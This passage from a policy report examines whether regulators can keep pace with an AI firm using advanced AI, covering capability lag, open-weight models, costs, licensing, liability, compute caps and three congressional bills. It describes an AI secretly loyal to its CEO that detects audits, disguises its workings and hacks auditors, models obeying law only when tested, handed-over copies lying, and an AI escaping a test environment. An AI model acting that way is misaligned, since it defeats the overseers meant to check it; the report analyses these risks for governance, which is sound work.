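| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this AI to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would meet or nearly meet this report's definition of superintelligent AI.

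Several of the methods rely on figures about one company, Anthropic, so the predicted dates agree more closely than they would if the evidence were independent. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, and self-reports may be exaggerated. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 per cent, and they have not worked out why it was wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that there may be errors.

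The evidence nevertheless points towards a shorter *T*. The forecasters also expect further acceleration, which matters because a single permanent doubling in speed would raise the firm's lead once and then leave it constant.

### How far behind a regulator has to be

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it. A regulator can use these models without any company's permission, so it need not trail the best public models by much more than open-weight models do.

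*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a proprietary model on public sale first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An agency that did not want to use a Chinese model could choose Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind.

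Most other estimates of open models' lag are between three and seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap is wider in cyber skills, which matter more to a security agency than general scores do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the leading open model trails the private frontier by six to seven months.

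Two studies give both *L* and *T*, so the formula can be applied to real figures.

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months and the doubling time of private models' task length at 5.5 months. The private models can therefore manage tasks about 1.74 times as long.
- The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports 5.7 months for both numbers in hacking, which gives a factor of 2.

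These studies probably underestimate the companies' real lead. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones, although some of that difference may come from outside providers running the open models badly.

There is little sign that the lag is lengthening. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed private ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warned that open models might not repeat the largest recent jumps by private ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If that and the slower private trend both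 continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Trends over such short periods often break, but this one suggests that *L* is not growing.

When progress accelerates, the lag must shrink to keep the ratio steady. If *T* halves, *L* must halve too. A regulator that needs a year to approve a purchase and train its staff will fall further behind even if open-weight developers keep pace.

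### Selling every model that a company uses

A regulator with enough money can buy the newest public model on the day of its release. Most of its remaining lag comes from the period when the company uses a model only in-house. Cotra proposes eliminating this delay by requiring AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. If a company's AI doubled every month and the company kept each model to itself for three months, the rule could cut its lead over a regulator that buys the models from a factor of 8 to a factor of nearly 1.

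The company might get around a rule requiring open sale by charging a price nobody could pay or by selling a weakened version. Open sale would also give criminals a model good at finding security flaws. Forethought's proposal to give trusted outsiders the same access as executives avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide whom to trust.

The regulator would also rely on an adviser that the firm had trained. Cotra therefore wants a second rule requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly train them otherwise. She says a third party would need to check compliance with both rules. That party would have to find any model that a company had failed to declare.

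Outsiders can't currently measure the in-house part of the lag. Ajeya Cotra wants companies to report their models' capabilities at fixed dates instead of only when they release a product, according to a summary of an interview with her, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. She favours making the reports public because small government agencies cannot interpret the evidence fast enough.

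### What a regulator can afford

An agency gains little from access to an AI it cannot afford to run, but the cost of running AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and about $6,000 in two.

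In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

If the price of using AI keeps falling, a regulator that cannot afford to examine an AI company properly now will be able to later. Suppose the examination would cost $100 million with the newest AI, and the regulator has $10 million. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the regulator can afford that same examination in about eleven months.

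But this estimate depends on what counts as the price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices only roughly halved each year. At that rate, the regulator would wait more than three years. Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text as they reason. If that continued, the regulator would never be able to afford the examination on the same budget.

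Zhu's last measure may be too pessimistic for a regulator that wants to repeat last year's task, since the regulator could use a cheaper model that is just good enough. Roodman and Bye's measure may be too optimistic, since a benchmark question is much simpler than an investigation. They find that prices fall fastest just after a capability first appears, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition forces the price down. A company without close rivals might keep charging that premium.

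Lower prices help the firm as well. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends as much as CAISI's annual budget in a little over two hours. Even if the company and CAISI had the same model at the same price, the company could run far more copies of it.

A regulator with little money is in a better position for simpler jobs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less.

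### What might slow the leader down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind these forecasts. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and treat AI as a normal technology, like electricity. They argue that new AI methods may arrive quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because they first had to reorganise their layout and workforce around it.

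The need for safety slows progress further. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, taught itself in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated trials and data collection, but that took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are so dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs.

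If they are right, regulators of most industries will have time. A carmaker with an excellent AI must still build cars and put them on the road, where anyone can measure the exhaust. But the argument about a permanent gap is premised on an obedient AI, so it applies to an organisation that keeps control of its AI. The lag formula works equally well for a single skill, such as finding security flaws, so it doesn't require a coherent idea of general superintelligence.

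Narayanan and Kapoor's view is least reassuring about AI companies that use models for their own research. Such a company can skip most of the slow stages because it needs no customers and no new factory. Narayanan and Kapoor attach less importance to how fast the methods improve because they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They also credit regulators such as the FDA with enforcing many of the limits on speed, so their optimism depends partly on regulators still being able to enforce them.

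Physical experiments will slow a leading company too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance less than the digital parts by 2030, though strong incentives and more money will speed them up. Where experiments remain slow, they hold back both the company and its regulator. If a drug trial takes three years, a regulator with a right to the data can see the results as soon as the company does. A widening gap is therefore more plausible in software than in chemicals or medicine.

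AI research involves experiments that need computing power, so the company with the most has an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than the gap in computing power suggests. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and a lead in AI capability of about seven months, so followers can evidently do a lot with less. Still, if AI capability doubled every month, a seven-month lead would make the leader's AI 128 times as capable. Epoch AI also finds that leading companies' spending on computing power is growing quickly, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

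Diminishing returns could also close the gap. Each improvement in AI makes research faster but may also use up the easiest ideas. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes six months, and the regulator stays a fixed number of months behind the company. If each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, five take about 20 months, and the company's lead, measured in doublings, grows. If each takes 125 per cent as long, five take about 49 months and the lead shrinks.

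METR's estimate suggests that the first case is currently closer to the truth, though part of the acceleration may come from hiring rather than AI. The first case cannot continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 30 months. Progress must slow at some point, and a regulator with a constant lag would then catch up. But the leader could reach that point first and have the most capable AI to itself in the meantime.

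Close rivals are the most immediate reason to doubt that one company will pull far ahead. As long as several companies are within a few months of each other, a regulator can buy AI from a competitor of the one it is examining. Cotra replies that a lead of a few months will matter far more once progress accelerates. She adds that it would be difficult to keep rivals level on purpose, and that a tighter race would leave companies less time for safety.

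### How a temporary lead could become permanent

In the earlier example of a burst, the regulator recovered because it kept receiving everything the firm had built, six months late. The lead could become permanent only if something stopped the regulator from receiving the firm's work.

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes one way this might happen. In the scenario, a company's AI is secretly loyal to its chief executive, and the company's rivals are three to six months behind. The company and its AI persuade the American government to combine the country's computing power in one project to stay ahead of China. The president effectively shuts down the rival projects and gives their computing power to the leading company.

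The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and demand that their own AI systems audit the leader's. The government agrees, but the leader's stronger AI recognises the tests, disguises its inner workings and hacks the auditors' equipment, so the audit finds nothing wrong. After that, the leader is the only company in the country still building AI, and it no longer has domestic rivals six months behind it.

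This scenario depends on several demanding assumptions. The company must know how to make an AI loyal while nobody else can detect the loyalty, and the AI Futures Project admits that these two conditions are in some tension. The company must also have a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants to seize power. The forecasters' guesses for the chance that a chief executive becomes a dictator this way range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming AI does not take over by itself.

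The scenario is useful mainly because it shows how much the company needs the government's help. The president, who could have refused, removed the company's rivals by using an existing law, the Defense Production Act. The company's lead of three to six months had not been enough to remove them. A government that wants to avoid depending on one company therefore has good reason to be careful about merging the others into it, even when national security seems to favour a merger.

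Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the leading company's recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. That would help a rival country catch up, but it would not help the company's domestic regulator.

A regulator could also make the gap permanent by no longer updating its AI, even without a conspiracy or superintelligence. Its lag would then grow by a month every month. If a firm's AI doubles in capability every six months, an agency that starts six months behind has half the firm's capability. After a year without updates, it has an eighth.

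## Which methods of past regulation would still work

An agency whose AI had fallen that far behind would still have the older tools of regulation. Some, such as testimony from a former employee, reveal what a firm knows. Others, such as the power to refuse a licence, let officials control a firm they do not fully understand. Regulators developed all these tools for firms staffed by people, and a firm that leaves most of its work to an obedient AI may lack what the tools depend on.

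### Finding out what the firm knows

Automation does the most damage to reports from employees. Suppose 200 people at a firm know about a hidden hazard, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that somebody reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If an AI does the work and only five managers know, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the managers never asked about the hazard, the chance is zero, because an obedient AI reports nothing unless the people in charge tell it to. Even before automation, reports were probably less likely than this calculation implies, because colleagues who fear the same boss do not decide independently. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, told no regulator for nine years.

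AI companies still employ many people who are willing to speak. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition cites several whistleblowers and complains that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. But speaking up is risky. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that one of them blamed the firings on their putting safety first.

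*Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock on preparing governments for advanced AI, calls for giving whistleblowers secure channels to the right government office and protection from retaliation. Both measures help only while there are employees to use them. The SAFE AI Act, an American draft bill, would let officials require companies to keep a set level of human oversight over AI development. The rule is meant to keep AI under control, but it would also keep some employees in a position to report problems, provided they understood what they saw.

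Employees can also refuse to take part. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis; an obedient AI would have carried them out.

Seized records could become better evidence, because an AI can log every instruction and every step of its work, whereas people settle many things in conversations that nobody writes down. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour.

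But the firm decides whether those records exist. It could tell its AI to keep no log, or to write every entry assuming a prosecutor will read it. When Volkswagen's supervisors wanted a document destroyed, they had to ask the engineers who had written it, who then knew what had happened. An obedient AI would delete the file and leave no witness. Governments' own contracts with AI companies often require the company to retain no data, according to Forethought, so a customer can easily ensure that the best evidence never exists.

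A duty to keep records therefore has to apply before anyone suspects anything. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. A broader rule could require firms to keep complete logs and make the daily commitments described earlier. The regulator would also need its own AI to read billions of entries. That AI might not have to be as capable as the firm's, since finding a mention of a toxic compound is much easier than inventing the compound, unless the firm's AI has disguised the mention.

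Outside measurement requires less from the firm than any other source of evidence. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that it has worked so well because outsiders could take products apart, use public science to predict how the products would behave, and read patents, which forced many inventors to publish how their inventions worked. Public science and patents do not help much with the most advanced AI models, because companies keep their methods secret and outsiders cannot reproduce the models.

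Measurement would therefore work much better on a carmaker that uses a superintelligent AI than on the company that built the AI. An exhaust analyser gives the same reading whoever designed the engine. The carmaker's AI could design an engine that detects when it is being tested, but the regulator can vary its tests without notice. If the regulator picks a road route at random from thousands, the only reliable way to pass is to keep emissions low on all of them, which is what the regulator wants. Harms that appear slowly are harder to catch by measurement, because regulators can't test for a compound they haven't thought of.

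Regulators can rely on complaints from rivals only if those rivals are capable enough to notice a problem and gain by reporting it. Hadfield's proposed registry could make regulators less dependent on the second condition. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained their most advanced models, what tests they ran and what they know about the risks. If one company reported a dangerous ability that the others had not looked for, officials could check the others' models for it without any company having to accuse another. But if one company were far ahead, no other company's report would describe anything like its newest model.

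Regulators have often learned from disasters what firms had not told them, as they did after the 737 MAX crashes, and AI incidents have already prompted legislators to act. When members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, one of its sponsors pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She called the incident "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The AI Kill Switch Act also followed what OpenAI described as an "unprecedented cyber incident".

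Legislators can learn from a disaster only if they can still act afterwards. Suppose each serious failure has a 10 per cent chance of being irreversible. A government that needs three failures before it acts has about a 73 per cent chance of avoiding an irreversible one, and a government that needs five has a 59 per cent chance. The disaster must also be traceable. Investigators can identify the manufacturer of a crashed aircraft, but they may not be able to trace a hidden fault in a product or a crime committed by an anonymous AI agent back to anyone.

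Regulators used to gain expertise by hiring people from industry. Someone who leaves a firm run by an AI could still help an investigator by explaining what the managers wanted and where the logs are. But the ability to do the technical work, such as chemistry, would stay on the firm's computers, so the agency would have to buy or demand access to a comparable AI.

An agency still needs people who can use AI well. Winter and Bullock warn that governments take a long time to build this capacity, so an agency that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late. Hadfield suggests that officials could learn by running a registry, since they would see disclosures from every developer in the market.

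### Powers that do not require equal knowledge

A regulator can deny a firm permission, fine it, or limit or stop its activities without understanding its chemistry. Somebody must still notice when the firm breaks a rule, and the rule must survive challenges from the firm's lobbyists and lawyers, who would have the same AI as its engineers. They could use it to object to every paragraph of a proposed regulation and appeal every decision. American agencies are badly placed to cope with this. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, making a rule already involves so much procedure and legal risk that they increasingly avoid it.

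Lobbying money has so far achieved less than its donors hoped. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. But both sides had similar tools, so this is weak evidence about a campaign in which one side has an AI far better at persuasion than anything its opponents can buy.

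**Licensing.** If a firm needs a licence to sell a product, officials can leave its application unapproved when nobody understands it. Without that requirement, the firm may sell the product until somebody proves that it is dangerous.

The United States ran an informal version of this in the summer of 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners, and that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had agreed to a broad launch. Five Democratic senators complained in August that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Opaque standards also make lobbying easier, because outsiders cannot tell when an official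 has relaxed them.

A licensing agency needs enough staff to examine what it receives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that approval requirements are only as binding as the capacity of CAISI, the American agency that tests advanced AI, allows. Suppose that five companies each submit four models a year and the agency can properly examine six. The other fourteen must wait or go through unexamined, and the companies will press hard for the agency to let them through. Because there are only about five leading developers, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

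Regulators can easily detect unlicensed sales, since a company cannot secretly sell a product to millions of people, but unlicensed use inside the company is much harder to find. The law can also keep a model off the market while the company appeals. Litigation delays then cost the company money, which gives it a reason to submit a good application rather than file many legal motions.

**Placing the burden of proof on the firm.** Nuclear operators must present a *safety case*, a structured argument that their plant is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that AI developers do the same before training their largest models. Regulators might later have to approve each training run in advance, as they do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer could not begin until it had convinced them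 that the risk was low enough.

A superintelligent AI could write a persuasive safety case for something dangerous. Even without finding the flaw, the regulator can reject every case it cannot check and require forms of argument that a weaker judge can assess, such as a formal proof or an argument whose conclusion would hold despite a few errors.

Requiring confirmation that a product is safe protects the public only if officials are willing to refuse products that are probably safe. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed products are safe, but the regulator can confirm this for only 40. It must refuse the other 50 safe products along with the ten dangerous ones. The firms would then appeal to the legislature, backed by customers who want the products, and they would often be right that the products are safe. Better methods of checking would make the rule easier to defend, because the regulator would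 refuse fewer safe products.

**Liability.** A court that awards damages needs to understand a harm that has already happened, which is easier than predicting every harm a product might cause. *Law Proofing the Future* argues similarly that the ordinary law of injury, contract and fraud would govern AI better than new rules written for it. It says regulators cannot gather enough information to write good detailed rules for a technology that changes so fast.

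In the water-main example, the firm received $60 million for work that cost it $5 million and did $150 million of unseen damage. If it had to pay for that damage with probability *q*, its expected profit would be (55 − 150*q*) million dollars, so liability would deter it from taking the job only if *q* were above about 37 per cent. If courts awarded ten times the damage, a probability of just under 4 per cent would be enough.

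The firm's AI would try to keep *q* low by making the harm hard to trace and the lawsuit expensive to win. Legislators can respond by raising the damages, requiring the firm to prove it didn't cause the harm, or starting the time limit for suing only when somebody discovers the harm. In the DuPont case, a five-year limit had already weakened the penalties by the time the EPA learned what the company knew. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft to make it easier for people to sue AI developers.

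Liability can't make a firm pay more than it is able to. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026, which would cover most accidents but not the worst ones people fear from AI. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is too late if nobody survives to bring one.

Regulators could still enforce caps on computing power, because training the most advanced models requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects and so easier to find than an email. Belfield forecast that by 2030 a single training run might use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

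An auditor can check declared chips without seeing the company's work. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large datacentre were secretly in use, 300 random challenges would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Officials would have to follow sales records and electricity use to catch chips that the company never declared.

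A fixed cap becomes looser as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years a company could stay under the cap and build a model that once required eight times the computing power the cap allows. Companies might also find ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Belfield accepts that either development would weaken his proposals. The cap would have to keep falling, and companies would lobby against each reduction. Winter and Bullock would therefore let agencies update technical definitions without a new statute. A limit on the number of chips is easier to defend in court than an official's opinion that a model is dangerous.

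Legislators could also limit the share of computing power that a company spends on research. This would slow the leader more directly, but officials would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think California might pass such a law early in 2027. A report commissioned by the state's governor had just recommended powers to cap AI's ability to improve itself and to order emergency shutdowns.

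**Compelled access to the firm's AI.** A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Developers that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A regulator that received the model could run its own copy and ask it about the solvent. The regulator would then have an AI equal to the firm's, so premise 4 would be false for that firm.

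A copy of the firm's AI given to the regulator might lie, because it might still obey the people who trained it. The regulator could ask it questions that officials had already answered by other means, or question many copies separately and look for contradictions. A very capable AI might anticipate both tactics. The firm might also hand over a doctored version, so inspectors would need to compare the copy's answers with those of the model that employees use.

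The firm's lawyers would probably argue that the model is a trade secret and that it could be stolen from the regulator. Hadfield answers the trade secret objection by comparing AI firms with taxpayers, who must disclose commercial details that the government keeps confidential. Theft is a real risk, but the regulator could reduce it by examining the model on the firm's premises.

The ban on deployment would matter far more than the fine, which seems too small. By Epoch AI's figures, the fine would add only about 1 per cent to what Anthropic spends on computing power and infrastructure.

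An order telling a firm to stop works only if officials know when to give it and can tell whether the firm has obeyed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

Hadfield's registry would make such an order easier to enforce against a model on sale. Businesses that buy AI would face penalties unless they checked that the model was registered, perhaps every time they used it. If the government suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model, and officials would not need to monitor every customer. She leaves open whether the rule should cover use inside a company. The government could not use an order to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

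Much depends on what the government must prove before it can block a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government do so if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

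A threshold of this kind favours a firm with a superintelligent AI, because the government has to defend a forecast and the firm's AI can forecast better. Legislators could add triggers that require no forecast, such as a missing log, a refused inspection or an undeclared model. An official can check these without understanding the AI. If the shutdown order also takes effect at once and the firm can challenge it only afterwards, the model does not keep running during a long court case.

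### AI that puts the law above its owner

Human employees have duties to the law as well as to their employer, and a few act on them. *Law-following AI* would be trained to do the same, following the law and not only its instructions. When Volkswagen's engineers objected to the cheating software, a supervisor told them to carry on. A law-following AI and all its copies would refuse to write it. Forethought discusses the idea for AI that governments use, and Cotra wants it for the models that AI companies sell and use themselves.

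The solvent example is less encouraging because the solvent passed every required test. The AI might break no law by recommending it or by leaving the hazard out of a one-page summary, so another law would have to require disclosure. American law already requires chemical companies to report certain risks that they discover. If that duty covered risks that a company's AI identified, a law-following AI would have to make sure that the report reached the regulator, and managers could no longer stay ignorant of a hazard by not asking about it.

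Legislators would have to choose whether an AI asked to help break the law should only refuse or also report the request. If it only refuses, the regulator learns nothing, and managers can rephrase the request until the AI agrees. If it also reports, every office has a constant informant. That might be welcome in a chemical plant, but it would give a government with oppressive laws a dangerous way to enforce them.

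Forethought lists several unsettled questions, including which laws the AI should follow and how it should decide whether an action would probably break one. An AI that refused whenever a violation was conceivable would be useless to a large company, but requiring certainty before it refused would permit anything a good lawyer could defend, and a superintelligent AI would be exceptionally good at constructing legal defenses. Forethought also mentions a narrower rule that AI systems must not help to undermine the constitutional order, though it expects compliance to be difficult to assess.

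Someone outside the company would have to verify the training. The verifier could read the company's instructions for how the model should behave, then test whether the model can be induced to break the law. A model that detected the test might obey the law only while being tested, so the verifier would also have to inspect the training data and watch the training. Finally, the verifier would have to confirm that the company was using the approved model, because the rule would achieve little if managers could switch to a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. Comparing the digital fingerprints of two models can show that they are identical, but it cannot reveal a third, undeclared model.

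Each verifier has a weakness. The company knows the most about the training but has a reason to overlook a loyalty in the model that benefits it. Private auditors have relevant experts but may depend on the company for access. Government evaluators could have a legal right to enter, but agencies struggle to hire experts, and a government might want its own AI to be exempt. Using two verifiers that answer to different institutions would probably be safer than trusting any one. None could yet guarantee success, since OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shows that even a developer that wants a well-behaved model may not get one.

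### Three proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a November revision of the bill that she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.
- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.
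- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Power | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
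| Licensing | No general licence | Yes, a model needs approval before release | Tests before release or in-house use, and a power to block release |
| Burden of proof | Mostly on the government, as there are no binding federal safety standards | On the company, which needs approval | Partly on the company, whose models must meet government standards |
| Liability | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers pay for unintended actions their models take against others |
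| Limits on computing power or growth | No | No | Yes, on the growth of capabilities or on what goes into development |
| Access to the firm's AI | Through independent verifiers | Through independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Orders to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |

The MONITOR Act takes full advantage of a regulator's power to refuse approval, but its approval requirement applies to releases, and an AI company could gain a great deal from a model it never released. The SAFE AI Act draft covers models that companies use only in-house, and its government evaluators might see things that aren't in any report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act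 Section by Section* (2026). The November revision added the risk that AI will start to improve itself.

Private organisations already employ some of the scarce experts needed as evaluators, so the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts might be quicker to put into practice. Government evaluators would not need a company's goodwill to keep their jobs, but CAISI would have to find and pay them.

Only the draft SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of progress. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. If a regulator is six months behind a company, slowing the company from one doubling of capability a month to one every six months would cut the company's lead from 64-fold to 2-fold. Officials would first need an agreed way to measure capability.

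The draft uses more of the older powers than either rival, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. By then, models would be eight times as capable if AI doubled in capability every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every three. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reserves them for a "serious and immediate danger", and somebody would have to recognise that danger before the evaluators were in place.

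### The methods compared

These verdicts apply to a firm that has left most of its work to an obedient superintelligent AI.

| Method | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who leave or report wrongdoing | Fails | Few people know anything, and the AI does not leak |
| Seized records | Works on a condition | The firm must keep complete logs that it cannot alter, and the regulator needs AI to read them |
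| Outside measurement | Works | It covers known harms that soon show in the physical world, but not slow or unknown ones |
| Rivals' complaints | Works on a condition | Rivals must be nearly as capable and must not share the secret |
| Disasters | Works on a condition | People must survive them, trace them and still be able to act |
| Hiring from industry | Fails | The expertise stays in the AI, so the agency needs access to a comparable model |
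| Licensing | Works on a condition | The agency must have enough staff and be able to find unlicensed use inside the firm |
| Burden of proof on the firm | Works on a condition | Officials must refuse whatever they cannot check, including some safe products |
| Liability | Works on a condition | Victims must be able to trace the harm, and the firm must be able to pay |
| Caps on computing power | Works on a condition | Officials must find undeclared chips and lower the cap as methods improve |
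| Compelled access to the firm's AI | Works on a condition | The regulator must receive the real model and be able to tell whether it answers truthfully |
| Order to stop selling a model | Works on a condition | Buyers must check its registration, and nobody may have downloaded it already |
| Order to stop using a model in-house | Works on a condition | Inspectors must be able to find every copy |
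| AI that obeys the law above its owner | Works on a condition | Outsiders must verify the training, and the law must require disclosure of hazards |
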